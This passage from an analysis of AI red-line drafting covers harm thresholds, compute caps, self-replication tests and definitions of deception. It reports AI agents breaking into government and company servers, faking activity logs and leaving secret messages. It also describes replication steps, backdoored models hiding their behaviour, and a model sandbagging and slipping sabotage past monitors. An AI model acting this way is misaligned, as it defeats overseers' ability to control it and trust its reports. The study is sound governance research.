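On the scale-and-effects test, the breach falls far short of a use of force, let alone an armed attack. Some of Schmitt's factors point towards force, because the effects were immediate and direct and the agent reached files that the government had not opened to the public. But severity is close to zero, since the agent injured nobody and did no known lasting damage. States also routinely spy on one another's files without calling it force. And because the Charter binds states, someone would first have to attribute the actions of a company's agent to a state.

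ENMOD does not apply, because the agent did not modify the environment and no one has identified a hostile purpose. A drafter might still borrow its definitions for an AI treaty, but they would fit this case badly. A data breach has no area in square kilometres. Its duration depends on what one measures, because the intrusion took place within about an hour, but the agency did not learn of it for almost three months, which is approximately a season. As for "severe", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Albanese as calling the direct implications "minor".

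Under SB 53, the agent's conduct probably qualifies. Breaking into a server is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI found out only in a later review, which suggests that no human was meaningfully supervising the agent. The harm was too small to qualify, however, and the breach also falls outside the categories of critical safety incident that require death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply without such harm.

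So the breach meets none of the harm thresholds, yet Albanese called it "completely unacceptable". These judgments are compatible because he objected mainly to the intrusion and OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Under Australian criminal law, intentional unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence however little damage it causes. But a lawyer interviewed for Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) explained that offences requiring intent are a poor fit for AI agents. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

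The tests would give different results if the harm were larger, for example if the agent had copied patient records on the scale of the 2022 Medibank breach or had destroyed payment data at a cost of $2 billion. In that breach, hackers took the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, an Australian insurer.

| Test | The actual breach | 10 million patient records copied | Payment data destroyed, at a cost of $2 billion |
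|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force, if a state were responsible | No | Probably not | States disagree |
| ENMOD's definition of "severe", borrowed for AI | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| SB 53's amount of harm | No | Unclear | Probably yes |

An effects-based threshold covers only the kinds of harm that its drafters included. The theft of ten million people's health records would be a national scandal, but it might cross none of these lines. It would kill nobody, and it is uncertain whether a loss of privacy counts as a loss of property, even though SB 53 includes intangible property.

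### Counting harm that has not happened

The main objection to effects-based thresholds is that nobody can cross one until the harm is done. Punishment afterwards may deter the next developer, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. A pure effects test also makes the verdict depend on luck. The agent looked for non-public medical data at two agencies and happened to get into a server that published statistics. If the same flaw had been in a server full of patient records, the harm could have been far greater even though OpenAI's precautions would have been no worse.

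Defenders of effects-based thresholds can reply that attempted or foreseeable harm should also count. SB 53 already refers to foreseeable risk. Australia's 2020 statement on cyber operations, one of the national positions that CCDCOE collects, uses the scale-and-effects comparison and includes consequences that a state intended or could reasonably expect. If such harm counted, an adjudicator could find a breach before anyone dies.

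With this reply, the approach loses much of the certainty that made it attractive. Anyone can check whether an incident killed more than 50 people, but judging whether a model poses a "material" risk of doing so requires estimating a probability. One competent evaluator might put the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. SB 53 gives an exact number of deaths but does not specify how likely they must be for the risk to count as material.

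Foreseeability also depends on the date. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, no developer could easily claim that such a break-in was unimaginable. But the Medicare breach came a few weeks earlier, so an adjudicator would have to work out what OpenAI should have expected on 19 June, while knowing what happened next.

Attempts are no easier to judge, because an attempt requires an aim. The agent was apparently trying to answer a question about medical spending. If the adjudicator counts only the effects the agent was trying to produce, those are a research answer and some files, neither of which is catastrophic.

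California's legislators, by contrast, narrowed some categories of critical safety incident for reporting to those that result in harm, according to the California Assembly analysis. A developer can usually tell whether someone was injured, but could argue for months about whether someone might have been. The drawback is that a breach like the one in June need not be reported under those categories.

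Australia is considering a broader rule, with no minimum amount of harm. The government's review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

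ENMOD's negotiators partly avoided this problem. Another of their understandings lists events such as earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in weather patterns, and treats widespread, long-lasting or severe damage as the reasonably expected result of causing them for hostile purposes. An AI treaty could likewise treat severe harm as the expected result when an agent takes control of a dam or a hospital network without permission. The adjudicator would then not need a death toll or a forecast. But the treaty would cover the Medicare portal only if the drafters had put government servers on the list. A ban on breaking into listed systems is also a rule about behaviour, and harm is only the reason for having it.

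## Lines drawn by measured capability: the case of self-replication

Evaluators can test a system before its release, so a capability threshold lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. As with a threshold of harm, nobody has to prove a harmful purpose. The developer can run the same test in advance to learn whether its system crosses the line, which it could not learn from a phrase like "material risk". Two governments that distrust each other can also each run the test and compare results.

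The timing of a red line matters especially for self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself. A developer can switch off a system that runs only on the developer's machines, but once copies run elsewhere, someone has to find and shut down every one. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety group Palisade Research, believes a system that nobody can shut down for this reason is not far off. If he is right, a red line that is crossed only once harm occurs would come too late.

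### Training compute as a proxy

A direct test can only be run on a finished model, and by then someone can steal the weights. Some drafters therefore use training computation as a proxy, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate the total before training starts.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption. If it stands, the developer takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but may still sell it.

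Others want compute limits that work as prohibitions. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning all AI development above an agreed amount. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a fuller draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards AI far more intelligent than humans. It has three limits:

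| Training computation | Consequence under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | The state reports the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft is aimed at superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No evaluator could safely test for that capability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An adjudicator then only has to count operations, and the draft specifies how to count them when a developer uses low-precision arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for using a numerical limit to settle such disputes.

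MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but writes that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. A cap on training computation is a proxy, and the capabilities it permits grow as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, close to the MIRI cap, without anyone splitting a training run to stay under it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

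The MIRI draft addresses this in two ways. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. That is a heavy restriction to impose to keep a proxy accurate, and it brings back some of the vagueness that the numerical limits were meant to remove, because inspectors would have to decide which research "materially" advances towards superintelligence.

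### The replication clause in the Beijing statement

Drafters of a red line on self-replication can try to define the capability itself. In its 2024 statement, IDAIS forbids AI that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". To apply that line, drafters would have to decide what nearly every word in it means.

- "Able to" points to a capability, as it does in the statement's cyberattack clause.
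- "Copy" might mean duplicating a file or starting a second running instance. A file on a disk does nothing until someone runs it.
- "Itself" might mean the weights or the whole deployed system. Many commercial models have no access to their own weights.
- "Improve" has no minimum. An agent that corrects an error in its own notes has arguably improved itself.
- "Explicit" leaves open whether a general order, such as "keep this service running", approves every copy that the order makes necessary.
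- "Human" covers any human, so a thief's approval would count as much as the developer's.
- "And" makes both approval and assistance necessary. Read literally, a system that can make a copy on request, but without help, is over the line.

A second sentence extends the ban to creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". That stops a developer from arguing that a slightly altered copy is a different system, but it gives no way to measure whether two systems' abilities are "similar".

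Combining "able to" with "without approval" creates a deeper problem, because approval doesn't change what a system can do. A system that can copy itself when its operator agrees can also do so when the operator refuses, unless a password or some other barrier stops it. It is therefore unclear whether the clause requires developers to keep this ability out of their models or only to put barriers around it. Summaries of the statement show the same uncertainty. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a ban on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. The World Economic Forum (2025), which refers to the Beijing statement as a similar idea, lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things a system must not do, which is a line about behaviour.

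### Breaking replication into tasks

Evaluators have made the idea more concrete by listing the steps a system would have to complete. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) was an early attempt. It used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new obstacles.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2025, has 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses 11 of them to track progress over time. These cover four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the report, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of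 the time on the 11 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

The results behind this average were uneven. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power in simplified tests, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. To replicate in the real world, a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed, which the UK AI Security Institute considered unlikely. It also reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

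A system's scores on separate tasks can be far from the capability that a red line is about. For example, a system with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete the whole chain about 13 percent of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the single-attempt figure understates the danger from a system that can try again. A clause that specifies a success rate must therefore also specify whether the rate applies to one stage, one full attempt or a series of attempts.

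### The Fudan claim

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that the line had been crossed. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they tested two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, started it in the folder that contained its own program and weights, told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, and gave no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. In some failed trials, Llama did not account for the copy needing its own language model, and in another a system shut down its own model by mistake.

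The same group then made the task harder. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether 32 models could copy themselves into a separate container, a walled-off part of the server that works much like another computer. The researchers left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the systems had to notice what was missing and install it. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. One of these had only about 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), few enough to run on a personal computer, and it succeeded three times.

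These results conflicted with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reports that their stronger models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies did not elicit their models' full abilities. The tasks also differed, since the companies had asked their models to install a small public model, while the Fudan systems had to install themselves.

The two models in the first study also show that a compute threshold can be a poor test for this capability. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (fragments of text). That gives roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama and 8 × 10^24 for Qwen. Both are below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so neither model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although both would exceed the MIRI cap.

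### Whether a copy in a prepared environment counts

In a forum thread named after the first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Joseph Miller said that replication in this sense was not an especially difficult programming task and had no clear link to self-improvement. Will Howard doubted that the result meaningfully crossed a red line, since ordinary computer viruses already copy themselves.

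The Fudan systems copied themselves as a virus does, but a virus copies a fixed program, while the Fudan copies kept the functions of the original, including whatever ability it had to get around obstacles. More importantly, neither study tested whether a system could get onto a computer whose owner wanted to keep it out. In the first study, the system already had access to the machine it copied itself onto. In the second, it had to log in to obtain the new container, but the instructions gave it the address and the password.

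The verdict depends on the definition. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as making a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device to which the system "has access", and their claim is sound by that definition. It also holds on a literal reading of the Beijing clause, because the systems had approval but no assistance. If replication must be unauthorised, the systems did not self-replicate, because the researchers had asked them to do it. Under the wider concept of replication and adaptation, the studies showed copying and some adapting, but very little acquisition of resources. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, addresses the disagreement by grading self-replication. It counts both a local copy and a copy on a neighbouring machine, but treats the second as much more complex and more relevant to risk.

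In May 2026, Palisade supplied part of what was missing. The models it tested had to find a security flaw in another computer, steal login details, transfer a model's files and start a working copy. After a single instruction, one Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, according to tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*. A larger Qwen model made working copies of itself in 19 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, but it installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Claude's result is therefore evidence that it can break into computers and install software.

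The machines had deliberate security holes. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved in the study, told the Guardian that the results might look much less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that moving 100 gigabytes of weights through such a network would be very noticeable.

His objection is strongest for large models and well-run networks. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices, which people rarely monitor. In one experiment they ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported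 that in simplified tests with some security steps removed, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled. Critics replied that the experiments did not show self-replication, since the controlling model had run elsewhere. This is again the dispute over "itself", because if the part that makes the decisions stays on the original machine, switching off that machine still stops everything.

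### A clause with a measurable trigger

A drafter could settle most of these disputes in the text:

> A developer may not release an AI system, or connect it to the internet, if the system can replicate itself. A system can replicate itself if, in at least two of twenty runs of the test in the Annex, and with no human help after the first instruction, it (a) gains control of a computer that nobody has authorised it to use; (b) installs on that computer an AI system, whether a copy of itself or a new one, that scores at least 90 percent as well as the original on a fixed set of tasks; and (c) leaves that system running and able to work for 24 hours after the testers shut down the original. Under the Annex, the inspectorate runs the test on an isolated network with the defences and monitoring of an ordinary medium-sized company, and gives the system a readable copy of its own weights.

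The numbers are placeholders because choosing them is a separate problem. The rest of the wording follows from the experiments. Paragraph (a) excludes copying to a machine the testers have handed over. Paragraph (b) replaces "itself" and "similar" with a score, and (c) ensures that the copy does not depend on the original. The Annex supplies the weights because the test is meant to measure what the system could do if its developer's security failed. A company that guards its weights well will object that the test penalises it for a theft that hasn't happened.

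None of the published results would establish a breach of this clause. The Fudan systems had permission to use the target machines, Palisade's network was too weak, and Anthropic had removed security steps. These results don't show that the models are below the line either, since nobody has run the specified test on them. The result of that test could depend on the network chosen. A drafter worried about TV boxes would add a second test on household devices, and some models that fail against a company's defences might pass that test.

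The clause defines the red line by what a system does in the test, so examining a borderline case means asking whether the inspectorate should count that conduct as a success.

Many agents divide a large job among sub-agents, which are often instances of the same model. Under the Beijing clause, these could count as exact copies made without explicit human approval, which would put a great deal of ordinary software in breach. Under the draft they do not count, because they run on computers the system may already use and stop when the developer shuts the model down. A sub-agent's actions still count if it does the breaking in. In some of Palisade's runs, the original system passed stolen login details to a sub-agent, which then carried out the replication. The inspectorate should count that as a successful replication, since the sub-agent is part of the system under test.

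Automatic scaling is harder to judge. A cloud service may start more instances of a model when traffic rises and close them when it falls. If engineers wrote the scaling rule, the model has done nothing to copy itself. But a company may also put an AI agent in charge of the servers, and the agent may decide to handle the load by starting more instances of itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests agents on tasks like this, such as balancing traffic and keeping a service running under threat of termination, and reports significant replication risks across more than 20 agents. Under the draft clause, extra instances inside the company's own account would not count, even a thousand that the company did not want, because the company can limit or close that account. The clause would apply if the agent broke into another customer's account to find more room.

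An authorised backup, in which an administrator tells an agent to copy its weights to a second server every night, should be the easiest case. It is under the draft, because the agent is allowed to use that server and the copy is not running. Read literally, the Beijing wording oddly forbids the backup if the agent can make it alone but accepts it if the administrator helps.

The draft covers a model that trains its successor only if the successor ends up on a computer the model had no permission to use. A model that designs and trains a more capable one in its developer's data centre, with a manager's approval, does not cross the line. The Beijing clause, which requires both approval and assistance, does address this case. The manager's signature would meet the first requirement but hardly the second. Deleting "that nobody has authorised it to use" from the draft would bring in successors,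 but also every sub-agent that runs independently of the original. A ban on self-improvement therefore needs its own test, one that measures how much of the research the model can do without people.

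## Lines drawn by behaviour: the case of deception

A red line for deception probably has to be based on behaviour. Any model that can write a novel can write a convincing lie, so a ban on the capability would cover every useful chatbot. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) accept in *Lessons from a Chimp* that models can deceive and will do so when told to. Researchers still disagree about whether models mislead the people responsible for them without being told to. The answer affects every other red line, because overseers can't enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do or has done.

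### The case for banning behaviour by design

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors set out the approach in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. The law usually penalises human misuse after it happens, but for machine behaviour they look to aviation and nuclear energy, where companies must show that a design is safe before anyone relies on it. An AI developer would likewise submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Russell and his co-authors call formal mathematical proof the gold standard. They also want compliance to be too difficult to achieve with a simple output filter, so that a red line pushes developers towards better engineering as well as forbidding bad results.

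*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 OECD article whose contributors write in their own name, takes the argument about proof further. It argues that once policymakers have defined a line precisely, developers must prove that their systems stay behind it, or redesign them if they can't. The required level of safety depends on how much protection people need, not on what developers can currently achieve. The article again compares this with nuclear power, where an operator has to prove that a plant is extraordinarily unlikely to fail, even if it doesn't yet know how to build one that safe.

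This argument is strongest for irreversible harm, since a fine does not restore control over a system that has escaped. The developer is also well placed to do the work because it holds the weights, the training records and the test results.

The drawback, as the OECD article concedes, is that developers of today's language models probably could not supply the proof. Applied literally, the rule would take most current models off the market. Supporters can reply that a safety rule changes nothing if every product already meets it. To opponents, legislators who want to ban a whole technology should do so openly rather than through the burden of proof. Whichever side is right, the behaviour has to be defined before a developer can prove that a model doesn't have it.

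### Two boundaries and the cases between them

The OECD article recommends that drafters reach a definition by describing conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases in the grey area until the remaining ambiguity is negligible.

The article's example is power seeking. The Beijing statement forbids an AI system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". That wording leaves open whether a persuasive answer counts, or whether an agent may acquire more computing power for a harmless task. The article tentatively suggests banning actions that give the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", perhaps with a list of special cases.

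Suppose an agent maintains a company's website. It may clearly ask for extra memory for an hour and then give it back. It clearly may not create a secret administrator account for itself. Two cases lie in between:

- The agent keeps a password that it received for one job, because it expects to need it again.
- The agent writes itself notes that make it much faster the following week.

Most drafters would probably forbid the agent to keep the password but allow it to keep the notes, as long as the operator can read and delete them. But the notes may increase the agent's future capability more than the password does, so the suggested definition gives the wrong result in both cases. The two cases differ in whether the operator can take the gain away. A better definition would therefore forbid an agent to keep access or resources that its operator has not approved or cannot withdraw.

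The method's main benefit is that hard cases expose faults in a definition before anyone has to enforce it. The hope that ambiguity will become negligible seems optimistic, because each new tool lets agents do new things. According to the article, self-replication should be easier to define because it involves identifiable actions, but researchers still disagree about whether the Fudan systems replicated.

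### Five definitions of deception

Deception also has clear cases at both extremes. An agent may write a story about a liar, but it must not falsify its activity log to hide a forbidden action. Existing definitions disagree about many of the cases in between.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view among philosophers is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Requiring intention excludes honest errors and accidentally misleading remarks. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates a formal version that Ward and colleagues published in 2023. In that version, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a claim that is false and that the deceiver does not believe. The last condition excludes a system that passes on its own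 mistake.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception as words or actions by a system that lead someone to a false belief, and then to behaviour that benefits the system. This definition leaves out intention and treats deception as a process over time rather than a single statement.

The Beijing statement forbids any system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the statement's other lines. The fifth definition is in California's SB 53, which lists among its critical safety incidents a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

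| Definition | False belief | Causation | Intent | Benefit to the system | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard philosophical view | Required | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ward and colleagues | Required, and the deceiver must not share it | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| *AI Deception* | Required | Required | Not required | Required | Not required |
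| Beijing statement | A misunderstanding about the other red lines | Required | Not required | Not required | "Consistently" |
| SB 53 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied by "to subvert" | Not required | Not required |

A definition of deception that includes intent requires the adjudicator to identify something like a purpose in the AI system. Replacing intent with benefit avoids this, but it is unclear what counts as a benefit to a model. This might be a higher score in training, continued operation or success at the current task.

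The Beijing clause is too broad because it requires neither intent nor benefit, and too narrow because it covers only systems that mislead "consistently". A model with very uneven abilities could regularly confuse its evaluators without hiding anything, and on a literal reading it would breach the clause. A system that reports honestly 999 times and lies the one time it has broken into a server is not consistently misleading anyone, although that is the lie its overseers most need to catch.

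### SB 53's deception clause and the July attack

SB 53's clause has four elements: the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer, do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause is part of California's definition of a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

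Arnold and Llerena applied the clause to the attack on Hugging Face soon after OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills, and they broke in to get the answers. The two lawyers found arguments both ways on whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents did get around restrictions and try to pass with stolen answers, but they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking of set targets, not deception or an attack on an outside company. The last element was the hardest to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the catastrophes in the statute.

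On 10 August, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation with new evidence on the first element. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are much better evidence of deception than a break-in, because they serve little purpose except to mislead their readers. The official's conclusion may still be right, because faked logs do not establish whether there was a catastrophic risk.

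The exclusion for evaluations makes sense in a reporting law. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and without the exclusion a company would have to file a report every time they succeeded. But if developers must prove they respect a red line, the same exclusion would remove most of the evidence, because the proof has to come from tests designed to elicit the behaviour. A prohibition should exclude only the runs in which testers told the system to deceive.

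OpenAI has proposed an addition to SB 53 under which developers would monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The wording does not depend on deception. An adjudicator could apply it to the July attack using server records, without asking what the agents meant to do. But it would not cover an agent that misleads its developer without accessing anyone else's computers.

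### What experiments on deception measure

To test for deception, researchers usually give a model a goal, an obstacle and an opportunity to hide something. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model managing a stock portfolio for a struggling company received an insider tip. It sometimes concealed the tip when reporting to its manager, and its written reasoning contained the plan to do so.

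In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests of covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. They also tested a possible remedy called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Starace and colleagues report that the training reduced but did not eliminate scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

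A lower measured rate of deception after training may mean that the model has become more honest, or that it has become better at concealing deception or recognising tests. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to deceive when they saw a certain trigger. Further training against the behaviour taught the models to hide it better. Ordinary models may not respond in the same way, since these had been trained to deceive, but the result is enough to show that an adjudicator can't treat a falling rate as proof of honesty.

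Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, have a more basic objection. They compare research on scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes and unconsciously prompted the animals to make the right signs. The excitement faded after one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed.

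Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI studies. In one chess study, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might just have played badly. In another study, a model wrote favourable comments for a car company and then did not mention this when an auditor asked about unethical requests. The researchers called that spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical. Many scenarios also push the model hard towards one outcome, for example by telling it to achieve its goal at all costs. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves at home.

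*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) offers a partial reply. In its pragmatic view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. An investigator can test such predictions without settling whether the machine has a mind. The paper acknowledges that this view is hard to apply to language models, partly because a model playing a role seems to hold its character's beliefs.

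The comparison with an actor also has a limit, because an agent with access to real servers takes real files, whatever role it is playing. The July attack did not depend on a story about a wicked company either. A contrived scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but Summerfield and colleagues are still right that estimating how often it happens requires realistic tasks and matched control runs in which the model has no reason to deceive.

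### What a reasoning trace can prove

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model sometimes writes down a plan to mislead in its trace, but an adjudicator can infer intent from this only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect bad behaviour from the trace. Evidence that a trace is monitorable does not establish that it is faithful, or vice versa.

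A model's written reasoning often does not show how it reached its answer, so a mismatch between the two is weak evidence of deceit. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review, models often changed an answer to match a hint, but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of those cases. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reach the right answer to school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, even though they had nothing to hide.

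Traces have also become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations undetected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The company found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

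An incriminating trace is still useful evidence, especially if the system then does what the trace describes. A clean trace from a model like Astra proves very little. It is most useful as evidence against long, complicated plans because, according to research cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can't do without written reasoning. A simple lie, such as a false "yes" to the question "did you run the safety tests?", takes no planning, so a clean trace is least useful there.

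Relying on traces to enforce a red line could also make them less reliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues, also cited there, found that penalising bad reasoning during training produced models that kept cheating while their traces looked harmless. If regulators punished companies for incriminating traces, companies would have a reason to train their models not to produce them. Outside inspection is also difficult because some developers, including OpenAI, show users only summaries of the reasoning, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. A treaty would have to give inspectors the raw traces and forbid developers to train on them.

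### A draft clause and four cases

A drafter can avoid the search for intent by comparing what a system does when it has something to hide with what it does otherwise:

> 1. A developer may not use or release an AI system that deceives its overseers, meaning the people and programs that supervise it.
> 2. A system deceives its overseers if, without being instructed to, it (a) makes a false statement about its own actions, abilities or safeguards, or hides or alters a record of them; (b) does so where an overseer would rely on the statement or record to decide whether to restrict the system; and (c) does so at least one percentage point more often when the truth would lead to a restriction than when it would not.
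> 3. The inspectorate measures (c) in 1,000 pairs of trials, where the two trials in each pair differ only in whether the truth would lead to a restriction.

Paragraph (c) supplies the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from many studies.

A model **hallucinates** that it ran a safety check, because such reports usually end with that statement. The statement is false, concerns the model's own actions and could mislead an overseer. But (c) excludes it if the model makes the same error equally often when nothing depends on the answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws the same distinction between a falsehood that training has made likely and one that a system favours because it misleads. A model whose errors reliably protect it from restrictions would breach the clause, even if its developer called them hallucinations. A made-up court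 case in a legal memo falls outside the clause because it isn't about the system.

**Role play.** If a user asks for a scene in which a spy lies to an interrogator, the clause does not apply, because the user asked for the lie and no overseer relies on the spy's words. The stock-trading experiment is harder, since the researchers supplied the role and the pressure but did not ask for a lie. Under the draft, the lie counts as the system's own conduct. Summerfield and colleagues might object that the model was following the script, and the paired trials partly address this. If the model also conceals harmless trades from its manager, secrecy is part of the role it is playing, but if it conceals only the illegal ones, an overseer has reason to worry regardless of the scenario.

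**A flattering answer.** Praising a user's bad poem is outside the clause, although Park and colleagues count flattery as deception, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* discusses their broad definition. Suppose an engineer asks whether a new safeguard works, and the model says yes because the engineer plainly hopes so. If it would also say no to an engineer who expected failure, it is following people's expectations rather than avoiding restrictions. This would not count as a breach under the draft, provided that the trials keep the engineer's expectations constant. It could be a breach under the Beijing clause, because the engineer is misinformed whatever the model's reason for saying yes. A drafter who cares more about what the overseer knows than about the system's motives should prefer the Beijing result here and add flattery about safeguards to the ban.

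**A concealed action.** An agent that enters a forbidden server and then edits its log commits the clearest breach, provided that it leaves its log alone after permitted actions. A badly written agent that deletes its log after every job would pass (c), although its developer should still fix it. For an incident like the July attack, the inspectorate would have to recreate the situation and run it again, so the developer would need to keep the exact model and its tools.

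The draft has at least one gap, since it doesn't cover statements that are true but misleading. Starace and colleagues cite research in which models misled people this way through careful phrasing. Adding "or misleading" after "false" would close the gap, but the inspectorate would then have to judge what a reasonable overseer would have understood.

### What clean trials can show

The one-point margin is lax for a system that handles millions of tasks a day. A treaty might instead require a developer to show that its system deceives overseers less than once in a million tasks. Suppose the developer has run n trials without a failure.

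If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 percent:

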